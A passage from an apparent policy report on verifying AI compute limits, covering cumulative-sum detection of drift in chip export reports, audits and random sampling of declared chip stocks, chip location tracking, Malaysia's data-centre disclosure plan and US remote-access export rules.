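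In this formula, z is the report's distance above the baseline, measured in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k from each z keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and C can never fall below zero. The alarm sounds when C exceeds a chosen level, h.

The usual choice for k is half the shift one wants to catch. Bourazas (2026) explains in the university lectures *Statistical Process Control* that this gives the shortest delay for a shift of that size among cumulative sum charts with the same rate of false alarms. To catch a shift of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.5. A common choice for h is 5.

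In an invented example, a government licenses AI chip exports to one country and reports the total to a legislative committee every month. The monthly total has averaged 1,000 H100-equivalents, with a standard deviation of 100. After the fourth report, officials quietly begin licensing more chips, and the true average rises to 1,100.

| Report | H100-equivalents | z | z − 0.5 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
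| 1 | 1,040 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 930 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,080 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 980 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,120 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1,060 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1,180 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1,020 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1,150 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,090 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 1,040 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1,170 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 13 | 1,080 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
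| 14 | 1,120 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The third report is slightly high, so C rises to 0.3, but the fourth brings it back to zero. From the fifth report on, C rises a little in most months, and it passes 5 at the fourteenth report, ten months after the policy changed.

Simpler checks would have missed the change. An alarm based on single reports is commonly set at three standard deviations above the baseline, which here is 1,300, and no month comes near that. The largest jump between neighbouring months, from 930 to 1,080, happened before the policy changed.

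The sum also helps date the change. C was last at zero at the fourth report, so the committee should ask what happened around then. The reports after the fourth average 1,103, which is a good estimate of the new level.

Researchers have applied the method to nuclear accounts, where the running series is the "material unaccounted for", the difference between a plant's recorded holdings and what a stocktake finds. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) used a version of it to look for protracted diversion. A poster by Yilmaz (2015) applies it to successive measurements of low-enriched uranium. The IAEA evaluates trends in the unaccounted-for material and its cumulative total. A cumulative sum is seldom the best test for any one pattern of diversion, but it works reasonably well for most of them, so it suits an inspector who doesn't know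 which pattern to expect.

### How long the alarm takes

Ten months is a typical detection time for a shift of one standard deviation. After such a shift, each report adds on average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to C, so C takes about ten reports to reach 5. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a more exact average of 10.38 reports.

For a single-report alarm set at three standard deviations, the average wait can be calculated from the normal distribution. After the shift, a report triggers the alarm only if it is at least two standard deviations above the new average, which happens about 2.28 percent of the time. The average wait is therefore 1 ÷ 0.0228, or 43.9 reports, matching the chapter's figure.

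This table converts the chapter's averages into time. Its last row shows how often each test sounds an alarm when nothing has changed.

| Lasting shift | CUSUM, reports | CUSUM, monthly / quarterly | Single-report alarm, reports | Single-report alarm, monthly / quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 38.0 | 3.2 / 9.5 years | 155.2 | 12.9 / 38.8 years |
| 1σ | 10.4 | 10 months / 2.6 years | 43.9 | 3.7 / 11 years |
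| 2σ | 4.0 | 4 / 12 months | 6.3 | 6 / 19 months |
| 3σ | 2.6 | 3 / 8 months | 2.0 | 2 / 6 months |
| none (false alarm) | 465 | 39 / 116 years | 370 | 31 / 93 years |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-report alarm and gives fewer false alarms. It loses this advantage when the shift is large. According to the textbook chapter, companies often run both tests on the same series for this reason, and a chip monitor could do the same with almost no extra work.

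The quarterly figures apply to quantities measured at a single moment, such as the number of chips in a country on the last day of the quarter, but they are too pessimistic for totals. When a quarterly report adds up three months of exports, some of the random variation cancels out, so a shift of one standard deviation in the monthly figures becomes a shift of 1.7 standard deviations in the quarterly totals. By a standard approximation, the cumulative sum detects this shift in about 14 months, compared with 10 for monthly reports. Monthly reporting therefore speeds up detection much more for quantities measured at a single moment than for totals.

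The cumulative sum's advantage over a single-report alarm is also smaller when the quantity keeps growing. Suppose a stock grows 1 percent a month and its reports scatter by 5 percent. The cumulative sum would sound the alarm at about the eighth or ninth report, and the single-report test probably by the eleventh. The fourfold speed advantage applies to a shift that happens once and then stays, as when an office adopts a new licensing policy.

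After an alarm, the inspector can make the test temporarily more sensitive by starting the next sum at h ÷ 2 instead of zero. This reduces the average number of reports needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35, and raises the false alarm rate by only about 8 percent. It would be useful when a government had promised to return to its old licensing practice, because the committee would learn sooner if the government hadn't done so.

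Even ten months may be too long to wait for detection. In the example of the stock at 60 percent of its cap, a country had 10.5 months in total, and filing, audit and decision would still have to follow detection. When a quantity is close to its limit, a fixed trigger should start the response. The cumulative sum is more useful when a quantity is far below its limit or, like an approval rate, has no limit.

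### False alarms

The rate of one false alarm in 39 years is for a single series, and a monitoring agency would follow many. If it tested 100 data centres every month, it would process 1,200 reports a year and get 2.6 false alarms, each of which might start a three-month audit. An agency that watched only for increases would get about half as many, because the published figure counts alarms in both directions.

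The agency can lower the rate by raising h, and this costs surprisingly little. The mathematician Gary Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, the average delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between them:

average delay ≈ ln(average reports between false alarms) ÷ D

D measures how much the reports differ before and after the change. For normally distributed reports, D is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives a D of 0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds ln(10) ÷ 0.5, or about 4.6 reports, to the delay. If the monitor knows how the reports are distributed before and after the change, no other test with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay (Lorden's standard).

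IAEA nuclear inspectors set the false alarm probability for their statistical tests at 5 percent or less. Depending on the inspection, they aim for either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detecting a real diversion, so the agency accepts that some of its checks will probably miss one. Each extra test also adds its own false alarms. Beedgen's *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* describes a program for nuclear accounts that runs three tests on the same series, with a single false alarm probability for all three chosen in advance.

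The published averages all assume that the reports vary independently, that they follow a normal distribution, and that the inspector knows the baseline and σ from a period when nothing was changing. AI chip exports fit these assumptions poorly. Buyers take delivery in large batches, one busy month often follows another, and there has hardly been a stable period from which to estimate a baseline. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China, for example, rose sharply in one quarter and then stopped, so nobody could estimate a meaningful standard deviation from them. Until several years of stable reports exist, inspectors can use a cumulative sum on chip exports to decide where to ask questions, but they will have to guess its false alarm rate.

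### Honest growth that looks like drift

A cumulative sum detects that something changed, but not why it changed. In the invented example, exports might have risen because a new chip came out and more companies applied, while officials' standards stayed the same.

The committee could separate these explanations by testing a quantity that demand affects less, such as the share of applications that officials approve, weighted by computing power. A wave of new orders then wouldn't by itself set off the alarm. The committee might still be misled if applicants changed their behavior, for example by not applying for shipments they expected officials to refuse.

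Everybody expects a chip stock to grow, so monitoring its growth calls for a different approach. Operators could declare a growth plan for the coming year, and the inspector could apply the test to the difference between the plan and the reports. If a data centre planned to grow 5 percent a month, the test would raise no alarm at that rate but would soon raise one if the stock grew 7 percent a month.

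This creates an incentive to declare an inflated plan, so the inspector has to compare the plan with the fixed baseline and the limit before accepting it. Comparing the plan with the baseline reveals declared increases that nobody has added up, but the inspector also has to compare actual growth with the plan to find growth that was not declared.

### An adversary who knows the test

If a government publishes its test's settings, someone who wants to avoid detection can use them to choose a smaller shift than the results above assume. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analysed an adversary who knows how rare the detector's false alarms must be and picks the shift accordingly. If the shift is small enough, the average detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than to its logarithm.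 A real alarm then takes about as long to arrive as a false one, which makes the test useless. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for continuous measurements.

To stay hidden, though, the adversary has to take less at a time. In the export example, these are the averages for permanent increases of different sizes:

| Extra H100-equivalents a month | Months until the alarm | Total extra by then |
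|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 800 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 38 | 1,900 |
| 25 | about 140 | about 3,500 |

The smallest increase brings in the most chips before the alarm, but this takes almost twelve years, by which time the early chips would be long obsolete. The test still largely works against someone who wants extra chips quickly. Whether 1,900 extra chips over three years are tolerable depends on the significant quantity the parties chose. If they are concerned about runs of 10^24 FLOP, even the first 800 would be far too many.

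Better measurement is the most direct remedy. If the random error in the reports were 10 chips instead of 100, an adversary who kept each increase the same size relative to that error would gain only a tenth as many chips. The IAEA's glossary describes the same weakness in nuclear plants, where a thief can take material and rely on measurement errors to explain the loss. It says the chance of detection is low where measurements are poor or the plant handles very large amounts. If nobody verifies certain entries in the books, such as material sent to waste, an operator can also use them to adjust the unexplained loss to any figure he likes. The equivalent in a data centre would be chips reported as broken and scrapped.

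Chips are easier to measure than uranium in solution because they are separate objects that an auditor can count, or sample if there are too many. A complete count has no random measurement error that could hide a small change. Rented computing and training runs are much harder to measure exactly, so small permanent increases will be a bigger problem there.

A monitor can also limit the running total, with no allowance for chance. The volume limit on H200 exports to China works like this, so an exporter gains nothing by splitting sales into small monthly amounts. But such a limit takes effect only when someone reaches it, so it needs its own trigger.

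An agency that knows which approval rate would alarm Congress could keep its own rate just below that level for years, and no law would prevent it. But officials who loosen a control lawfully usually have no reason to hide it this carefully.

### Clustering just below a threshold

Tests for change can't find a user who has stayed just below a limit from the start. A developer that trains a model just below the MIRI draft's ban threshold every month produces a flat series. The time-to-limit formula can't find this developer either, because with zero growth the time left is infinite.

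An inspector can instead look at many users at one moment. Without a limit, the number of training runs should change smoothly with their size. If the limit affects what people do, unusually many runs will be just below it. Suppose in one year developers declare 6 runs between 7 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP, 4 between 8 and 9 × 10^23, and 14 between 9 × 10^23 and the ban. Based on the first two groups, we would expect about 5 runs in the last. Chance alone would produce 14 or more runs there less than once in a thousand years.

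Such a cluster suggests that many developers would do more if the limit rose, so pressure to raise it is likely. It doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, because the developers may be doing only what the treaty allows, as Nvidia did under the 2023 rule when it designed the H20.

A cluster of declarations just below a limit can also hide violations, because a user who has exceeded the limit will usually declare a figure just inside it, as Japan did with its overweight cruisers. Auditors could sensibly start with these declarations, which they would rarely examine if they picked sites purely at random.

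Some clustering at a limit has innocent causes. Manufacturers commonly sell AI chips in servers of eight, so many owners would have exactly 16 chips even without a treaty, and 16 is the most they could keep unmonitored under MIRI's draft. People also like round numbers when planning budgets and training runs. The inspector should compare the distribution with one from before the parties announced the limit, so someone must collect that data while the treaty is still under negotiation.

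## Auditing declared chip stocks and data centre capacity

A trigger or a cumulative sum test is only as reliable as the reports it uses, and an operator close to a limit has a reason to report too few chips. Auditors therefore need evidence that the operator doesn't control. They can compare the operator's declared stock of AI chips with manufacturers' sales records, and inspectors can then examine a random sample of the hardware. The operator, auditors and inspectors repeat these steps every month or quarter.

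No international agreement yet requires audits of declared AI chip stocks and data centre capacity, but national plans have begun to include parts of them. In late 2026 Malaysia planned to make data centres disclose the chips they import, and the US Congress was close to requiring a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

### What the operator declares

A useful declaration lists each chip's type, serial number, owner and site, along with each site's power supply. Auditors can use the chip types to calculate aggregate TPP, which a cap on stocks could limit. They can use the serial numbers to find each chip in the manufacturer's records and notice if two operators declare the same one. The declaration needs to list the owner as well as the site because many data centres rent space to companies that bring their own hardware.

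A site's power supply sets a rough upper limit on how many chips it can run. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, an H100-equivalent draws about 1 kilowatt, so a site with a 10-megawatt supply that declares 4,000 H100s could power about 6,000 more. An inspector can ask the operator about the unused capacity, which may simply be for planned expansion.

Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factories, and then monitoring them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres because every advanced chip comes from the same narrow supply chain.

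Manufacturers' records also cover chips that nobody declared, but they name the first buyer, who may have resold them. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a late-2026 case in which Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. The record helped investigators trace the servers only after someone had found them.

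### Balancing the books

Auditors can test a declaration with the same arithmetic that nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements = closing stock

In an invented example, an operator declares 20,000 chips at the start of a quarter. The second column uses the operator's figure for deliveries, and the third uses the suppliers' figure.

| Entry | Operator's receipts | Suppliers' receipts |
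|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Receipts | + 3,000 | + 3,150 |
| Transfers to other operators | − 500 | − 500 |
| Retirements | − 200 | − 200 |
| Expected closing stock | 22,300 | 22,450 |
| Chips counted | 22,180 | 22,180 |
| Missing | 120 | 270 |

The operator's own figures show 120 chips missing. The suppliers' records raise that to 270, because the operator left 150 delivered chips out of its books. If only those 150 had been missing, the operator's books would have balanced. A balance based only on the operator's figures can therefore reveal carelessness, but not a purchase the operator concealed from the start.

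The other entries need outside confirmation too. Each of the 500 transferred chips should appear as a receipt in somebody else's declaration. Operators could keep the 200 retired chips until an inspector has recorded their serial numbers. Auditors should also draw up a separate balance for each type of chip. If someone replaced 100 B300s with 100 H100s, the chip count would stay the same, but the total TPP would fall by about 4.4 million.

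Once auditors have allowed for chips in transit or under repair, an honest operator's declared stock should exactly match the number they count, whereas an honest nuclear plant can still have some unexplained loss of material.

The balance is also useful when nobody has done anything wrong. This operator's stock grew by 11 percent in three months, and all of that growth may have been lawful. A monitor tracking how fast a country is approaching its cap needs that figure, once verified, to add to earlier growth since the fixed baseline.

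### How many chips to check

Inspectors may not have time to read 22,000 serial numbers, but a random sample can tell them a lot. If a share p of the declared chips is missing and they check n chips, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1 percent missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding a chip where it should be. The chance that 300 checks in a row all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, which leaves a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The number of checks for any other share follows from the same formula:

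n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 checks if 1 percent of the chips are missing and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. A good shortcut is 3 divided by p, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. Conversely, if 300 checks find every chip in place, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent are missing, though they can't conclude that none are.

The number of checks needed to detect a given missing share hardly depends on the size of the stock. Finding a 1 percent gap takes about 294 checks in a stock of 10,000 chips and 298 in a stock of 100,000. But a violator needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the stock they make up. For example, 780 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

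| Declared stock of H100s | Share missing if 780 are gone | Checks for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8 percent | about 37 |
| 100,000 | 0.78 percent | about 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.078 percent | about 3,840 |

Checking that no more than a given number of chips are missing is therefore roughly a hundred times harder in the largest stock than in the smallest. Even 3,840 checks are manageable, though. If one inspector could verify 100 chips a day, a team of ten would finish in four days, not counting travel between sites.

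### Why repetition catches slow losses

If another 0.1 percent of the declared chips goes missing each month, and inspectors check 300 at the end of every month, they will probably find none missing the first time. Each later check is more likely to reveal a missing chip because more are gone. The chance that at least one check has revealed the loss also grows as the checks are repeated.

| Month | Missing | Chance that this month's check finds a gap | Chance of detection so far |
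|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| 2 | 0.2 percent | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 3 | 0.3 percent | 59 percent | 84 percent |
| 4 | 0.4 percent | 70 percent | 95 percent |

The chance of detection reaches 95 percent in the fourth month, after 1,200 checks. If there had been only a single loss of 0.1 percent, inspectors would have needed ten months and 3,000 checks to reach the same probability.

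Whether four months is soon enough depends on what the missing chips could do. A stock of 100,000 H100s would lose 100 chips a month, and the accumulating missing chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half months. The third monthly check would be the last before the run ended, and the chance of detecting the loss by then would be 84 percent. Sampling 500 chips a month would increase that chance to 95 percent.

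Checking 300 chips every month would find the gap sooner on average than checking 900 every quarter, after 2.4 months compared with 3.2. Monthly checks would also catch a sudden loss sooner and make it harder for an operator to bring chips back just for the inspection. However, a single quarterly check would have a 93 percent chance of finding the gap at the end of the third month, compared with 84 percent for three monthly checks, because all 900 chips would be checked when the gap was largest.

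### Where the sampling formula goes wrong

These probabilities hold if inspectors draw chips independently and at random from the whole declared stock. But AI chips usually sit in servers of eight. An inspector who opens 38 servers sees 304 chips, but if whole servers are missing, the inspector has made only 38 independent checks. The chance of finding a 1 percent gap then falls from 95 to 32 percent. Inspectors should therefore pick 300 servers at random and check at least one chip in each.

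Picking sites first causes the same problem on a larger scale. If all the missing chips belong to one site out of 50 and inspectors visit five at random, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check at each one.

The operator must not know the sample in advance, so inspectors should choose it after the declaration is final and visit soon afterwards. They must also be able to tell the declared chip from a substitute. If a check detects a substitute only half the time, they need twice as many checks.

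Honest mistakes cause false alarms. Suppose that 0.5 percent of an operator's chips are under repair or in a different rack from the one recorded. A sample of 300 chips would then include at least one discrepancy 78 percent of the time, even though nothing was wrong. The audit needs a rule for resolving these discrepancies, such as requiring the operator to produce the chip within two days.

A confirmed gap in a sample is weak evidence of how many chips are missing overall. One missing chip in a sample of 300 is statistically consistent with anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.8 percent of the declared stock being missing, so the sensible next step is to check a much larger sample or count every chip.

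The formula covers only declared chips. To find undeclared chips at a known site, inspectors also need to check a sample of the hardware they see there against the declaration.

### Other checks on a declared site

Each further source of evidence can catch something that a sample misses.

| Check | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | large mismatches between declared chips and actual load | exact numbers, small losses |
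| Satellite images | large sites and new construction | small sites, and what is inside |
| Cameras | chips leaving between inspections | chips that were never in view |
| Design inspection | the most hardware a building could power and cool | chips at other sites |
| Chip location verification | frequent checks without a visit | chips that don't report |
| Supplier records | chips sold but not declared | resale after the first purchase |
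| Whistleblowers | deliberate concealment | schemes with few, loyal participants |

In a design inspection, inspectors compare the building, including its transformers, cooling equipment and network connections, with its declared plans. They need to do this thoroughly once, and again only after construction work. Cameras are most useful between visits, but they depend on the host's continued consent. In 2022, for example, Iran removed many of the IAEA's cameras.

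The papers on verification broadly agree about which of these methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart say that, unlike inspections, the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

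Baker and colleagues call only one of the six layers, whistleblower programmes, ready to implement, though they are unsure how well these would work against a state. They expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a supplement because the images are less robust. Their working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Its conclusions may not apply to a cap as low as the MIRI draft's, under which 17 H100s in a basement would be a violation.

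Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already know about. They think it is technically sufficient today to combine physical access, cameras and chip tracking from the factory onwards, because inspectors could shut down a whole facility if they remained unsure what it was doing. They didn't assess whether any government or company would accept this.

An audit that only checks how many chips there are and where they are can rely mostly on older methods, since much of the unfinished technology is for determining what chips are computing.

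### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a signal quickly. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2

The division by 2 accounts for the signal's round trip. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 37 milliseconds. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, since ordinary network delay can make a nearby chip look distant.

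The inspector must also know that the answer came from the right chip, so each chip signs its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced American AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The bill as drafted would allow tracking through facility inspections, statements by the company, or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

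These methods differ greatly in strength, because a signal from the chip gives the government new evidence while a company's statement is only another declaration. If the final text leaves the choice of method open, the Commerce Department could later accept weaker methods without a change in the law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

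On 30 November Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes, which made the association's objection harder to maintain. It will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software runs on the customer's servers and sends data to Nvidia. It uses these data, along with communication delays, to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can then show the results to BIS during its audits.

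Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the system can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia hasn't said when it will start requiring foreign neoclouds to use the system. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

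A stolen or resold chip would probably stop reporting its location. Location software is therefore most useful if someone investigates every chip that stops doing so, including the many that have broken down or lost their connection.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Chip Security Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the Act could become law, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland describes the Act's requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the government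 might accept an audit of stocks instead of signals from the chips.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is a good test of capacity declarations because it has many new data centres and the United States has pressed it to stop chips from passing through to China. It has imposed its own controls on the export and transit of advanced US chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

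Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a law under consideration would require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) they import. By then, 55 of 117 approved projects had begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Johari said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. He wants to ensure that restricted chips are for domestic use, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

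Import figures give only the receipts in the material balance. A company that imported 1,000 chips and sent them abroad a month later would have declared its imports correctly. To detect the re-export, the government would also need someone to count the closing stock. The minister hasn't said whether operators must give chip models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. He has urged Nvidia to disclose who buys its chips, which would at least let Malaysia check the declared imports.

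Electricity data are supposed to help fill this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says the idea has some merit, but notes that chips' real power use varies and that physical audits are lacking. It says that working out the number of chips from a site's power use alone is "virtually impossible".

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose an H100, including its share of server and cooling power, draws 1 kilowatt when busy and half a kilowatt when mostly idle. A steady load of 10 megawatts could then mean 10,000 busy chips or 20,000 mostly idle ones. If 1 percent of the 10,000 busy chips disappeared, the load would fall by only 0.1 megawatts, and normal changes in the operator's workload could easily hide that drop.

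Power data are still a good way to detect that a large number of chips never arrived or have left. On the same assumptions, 5,000 H100s would draw at least 2.5 megawatts even when mostly idle. If their importer used only half a megawatt, most of the chips would have to be switched off or elsewhere, and officials would know which site to inspect.

Malaysia already has some figures for this comparison. w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent 'phantom' power demand by data centers* reports that supply agreements require data centres to declare their annual electricity demand. The government also plans to charge them for capacity they reserve but don't use, which should discourage inflated declarations.

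Later in November, Johari limited the plan to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This limit makes sense for a government mainly concerned with American sanctions, and spares operators from listing ordinary graphics cards. But it leaves out Chinese AI chips and American chips below the thresholds, so the declarations couldn't show Malaysia's total AI computing power.

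The limit also makes Malaysia's information depend on US decisions. If the United States removed a chip from its controls, data centres in Malaysia would presumably no longer have to declare it, much as increases in the old MTOPS limit freed exporters from reporting.

The plan may change before it takes effect. If the government approves the data centre bill, the digital ministry expects to present it to Parliament in 2027.

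### Undeclared sites and smuggled chips

A country could pass every audit of its declared data centres while hiding others. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the equipment needed by sites of different sizes and show that outsiders' ability to find a hidden site depends mainly on its size.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. That combination is unusual, since only 3 percent of smaller US commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

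In one test on satellite images, an automatic classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. This is consistent with the analysis above, although the test covered few small sites. Aircraft could take sharper pictures, but they need permission to fly over the country, and their pictures would also show only the outside of buildings.

Electricity records are no easier to interpret for hidden sites than for declared ones. A site that draws 10 megawatts around the clock could be a data centre, but it could also be a factory, hospital or cryptocurrency mine. A hidden site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

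How easily satellites could find a violator's data centre depends on the cap. The 780 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month draw about 0.8 megawatts, far too little for satellites to find reliably. Two of the other treaty proposals set the cap at 10^27 FLOP. To reach that in a year, a violator would need about 64,000 H100s and 64 megawatts. A site that large would be difficult to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government could conceal sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

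Production figures give an upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI couldn't trace about 4.5 million of the world's frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China in general and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

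That million isn't an estimate of smuggling, because it includes chips whose lawful owners haven't attracted any researcher's attention and excludes smuggled chips that Epoch has already attributed to China or to a first buyer elsewhere. It is still a lot of untracked computing power. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could in principle perform 10^24 operations in about half an hour.

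Under weak enforcement, the Institute for Progress assumes that 276,000 B300-equivalents will be smuggled in 2026, which also equals about a million H100s by TPP. Neither figure comes from an inspection, and they match only by coincidence, because the other is what remains of a worldwide count rather than an assumption about one year's smuggling.

Even incomplete declarations could narrow this uncertainty. A chip that an auditor finds at its declared site can't be in a hidden cluster, so the largest possible hidden cluster shrinks as lawful owners report their chips. But if only a few friendly countries take part, most of the unexplained chips will remain unaccounted for.

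### Keeping the declarations confidential

Counting chips requires no access to AI models, training data or code, the secrets that Baker and colleagues most want to protect. But the list of chips is also sensitive, because competitors can use it to see how fast a company is growing and an enemy can use it to locate the company's most important data centres. Chips that report their location might reduce the second risk, because they could report only a general area.

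Contracts can also hinder audits. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that most data centre operators in the country have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Companies that only rent out space may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Tan suggested that the government first set up a secure reporting channel.

Rival governments might accept a sealed list of declared chips. The operator would combine each chip's declaration with a secret random number, turn the result into a fixed-length code (a cryptographic hash) and hand over only the codes. Inspectors would pick 300 codes at random, and the operator would reveal the chips behind them while keeping the remaining entries secret. The operator couldn't change an entry after the selection, because it would no longer match its code.

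The sampling mathematics works just as well with a sealed list, but inspectors couldn't calculate aggregate TPP, compare every chip with the manufacturers' records or check whether two operators had declared the same chip. Inspectors need aggregate TPP to track a country's growth towards a cap, so operators would have to disclose at least the number of chips of each type.

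## Reporting who uses the compute and for what

An inspector could find every declared chip in its rack and still not know who was using them. Suppose a data centre in Japan owns 1,000 H100s and rents them out over the internet. If a Chinese company became the main tenant, the inspector would still find every chip in place, but the company would be using chips that it would need an American licence to import.

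A count of chips doesn't show what they are computing either. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, an operator might declare the same 1,000 H100s for a customer-service chatbot and train a model on them instead. At half their peak speed, the chips could finish a run of that size in 23 days, so nearly four such runs would fit between two quarterly inspections.

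Usage reports can fill both gaps if they identify the customer, the amount of computing power and the purpose. Cloud providers already know the amount because they bill for it, but they often know much less about who owns a customer and what the customer is doing.

### The American rule on remote access

The most detailed attempt so far to get compute use reported is section 744.24 of the US export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now treats renting out a chip's computing power as a form of diversion, much like shipping the chip to China.

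A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

It takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review. That is a small cluster by commercial standards, but a tenant just below the threshold, with 757 H100s averaging half their peak speed, could still repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in about four months.

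The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. Sites count as linked if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a job over several of its own buildings. The count also seems to combine the chips of all covered companies at a site, so two companies with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold.

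Suppliers to a small site can need a licence even below the threshold. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now reads its 2023 rule as having already required a licence if a covered company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its computing power. A Chinese company that rented 500 of a site's 800 H100s would be well below 12,000,000 TPP but over the 50 percent limit.

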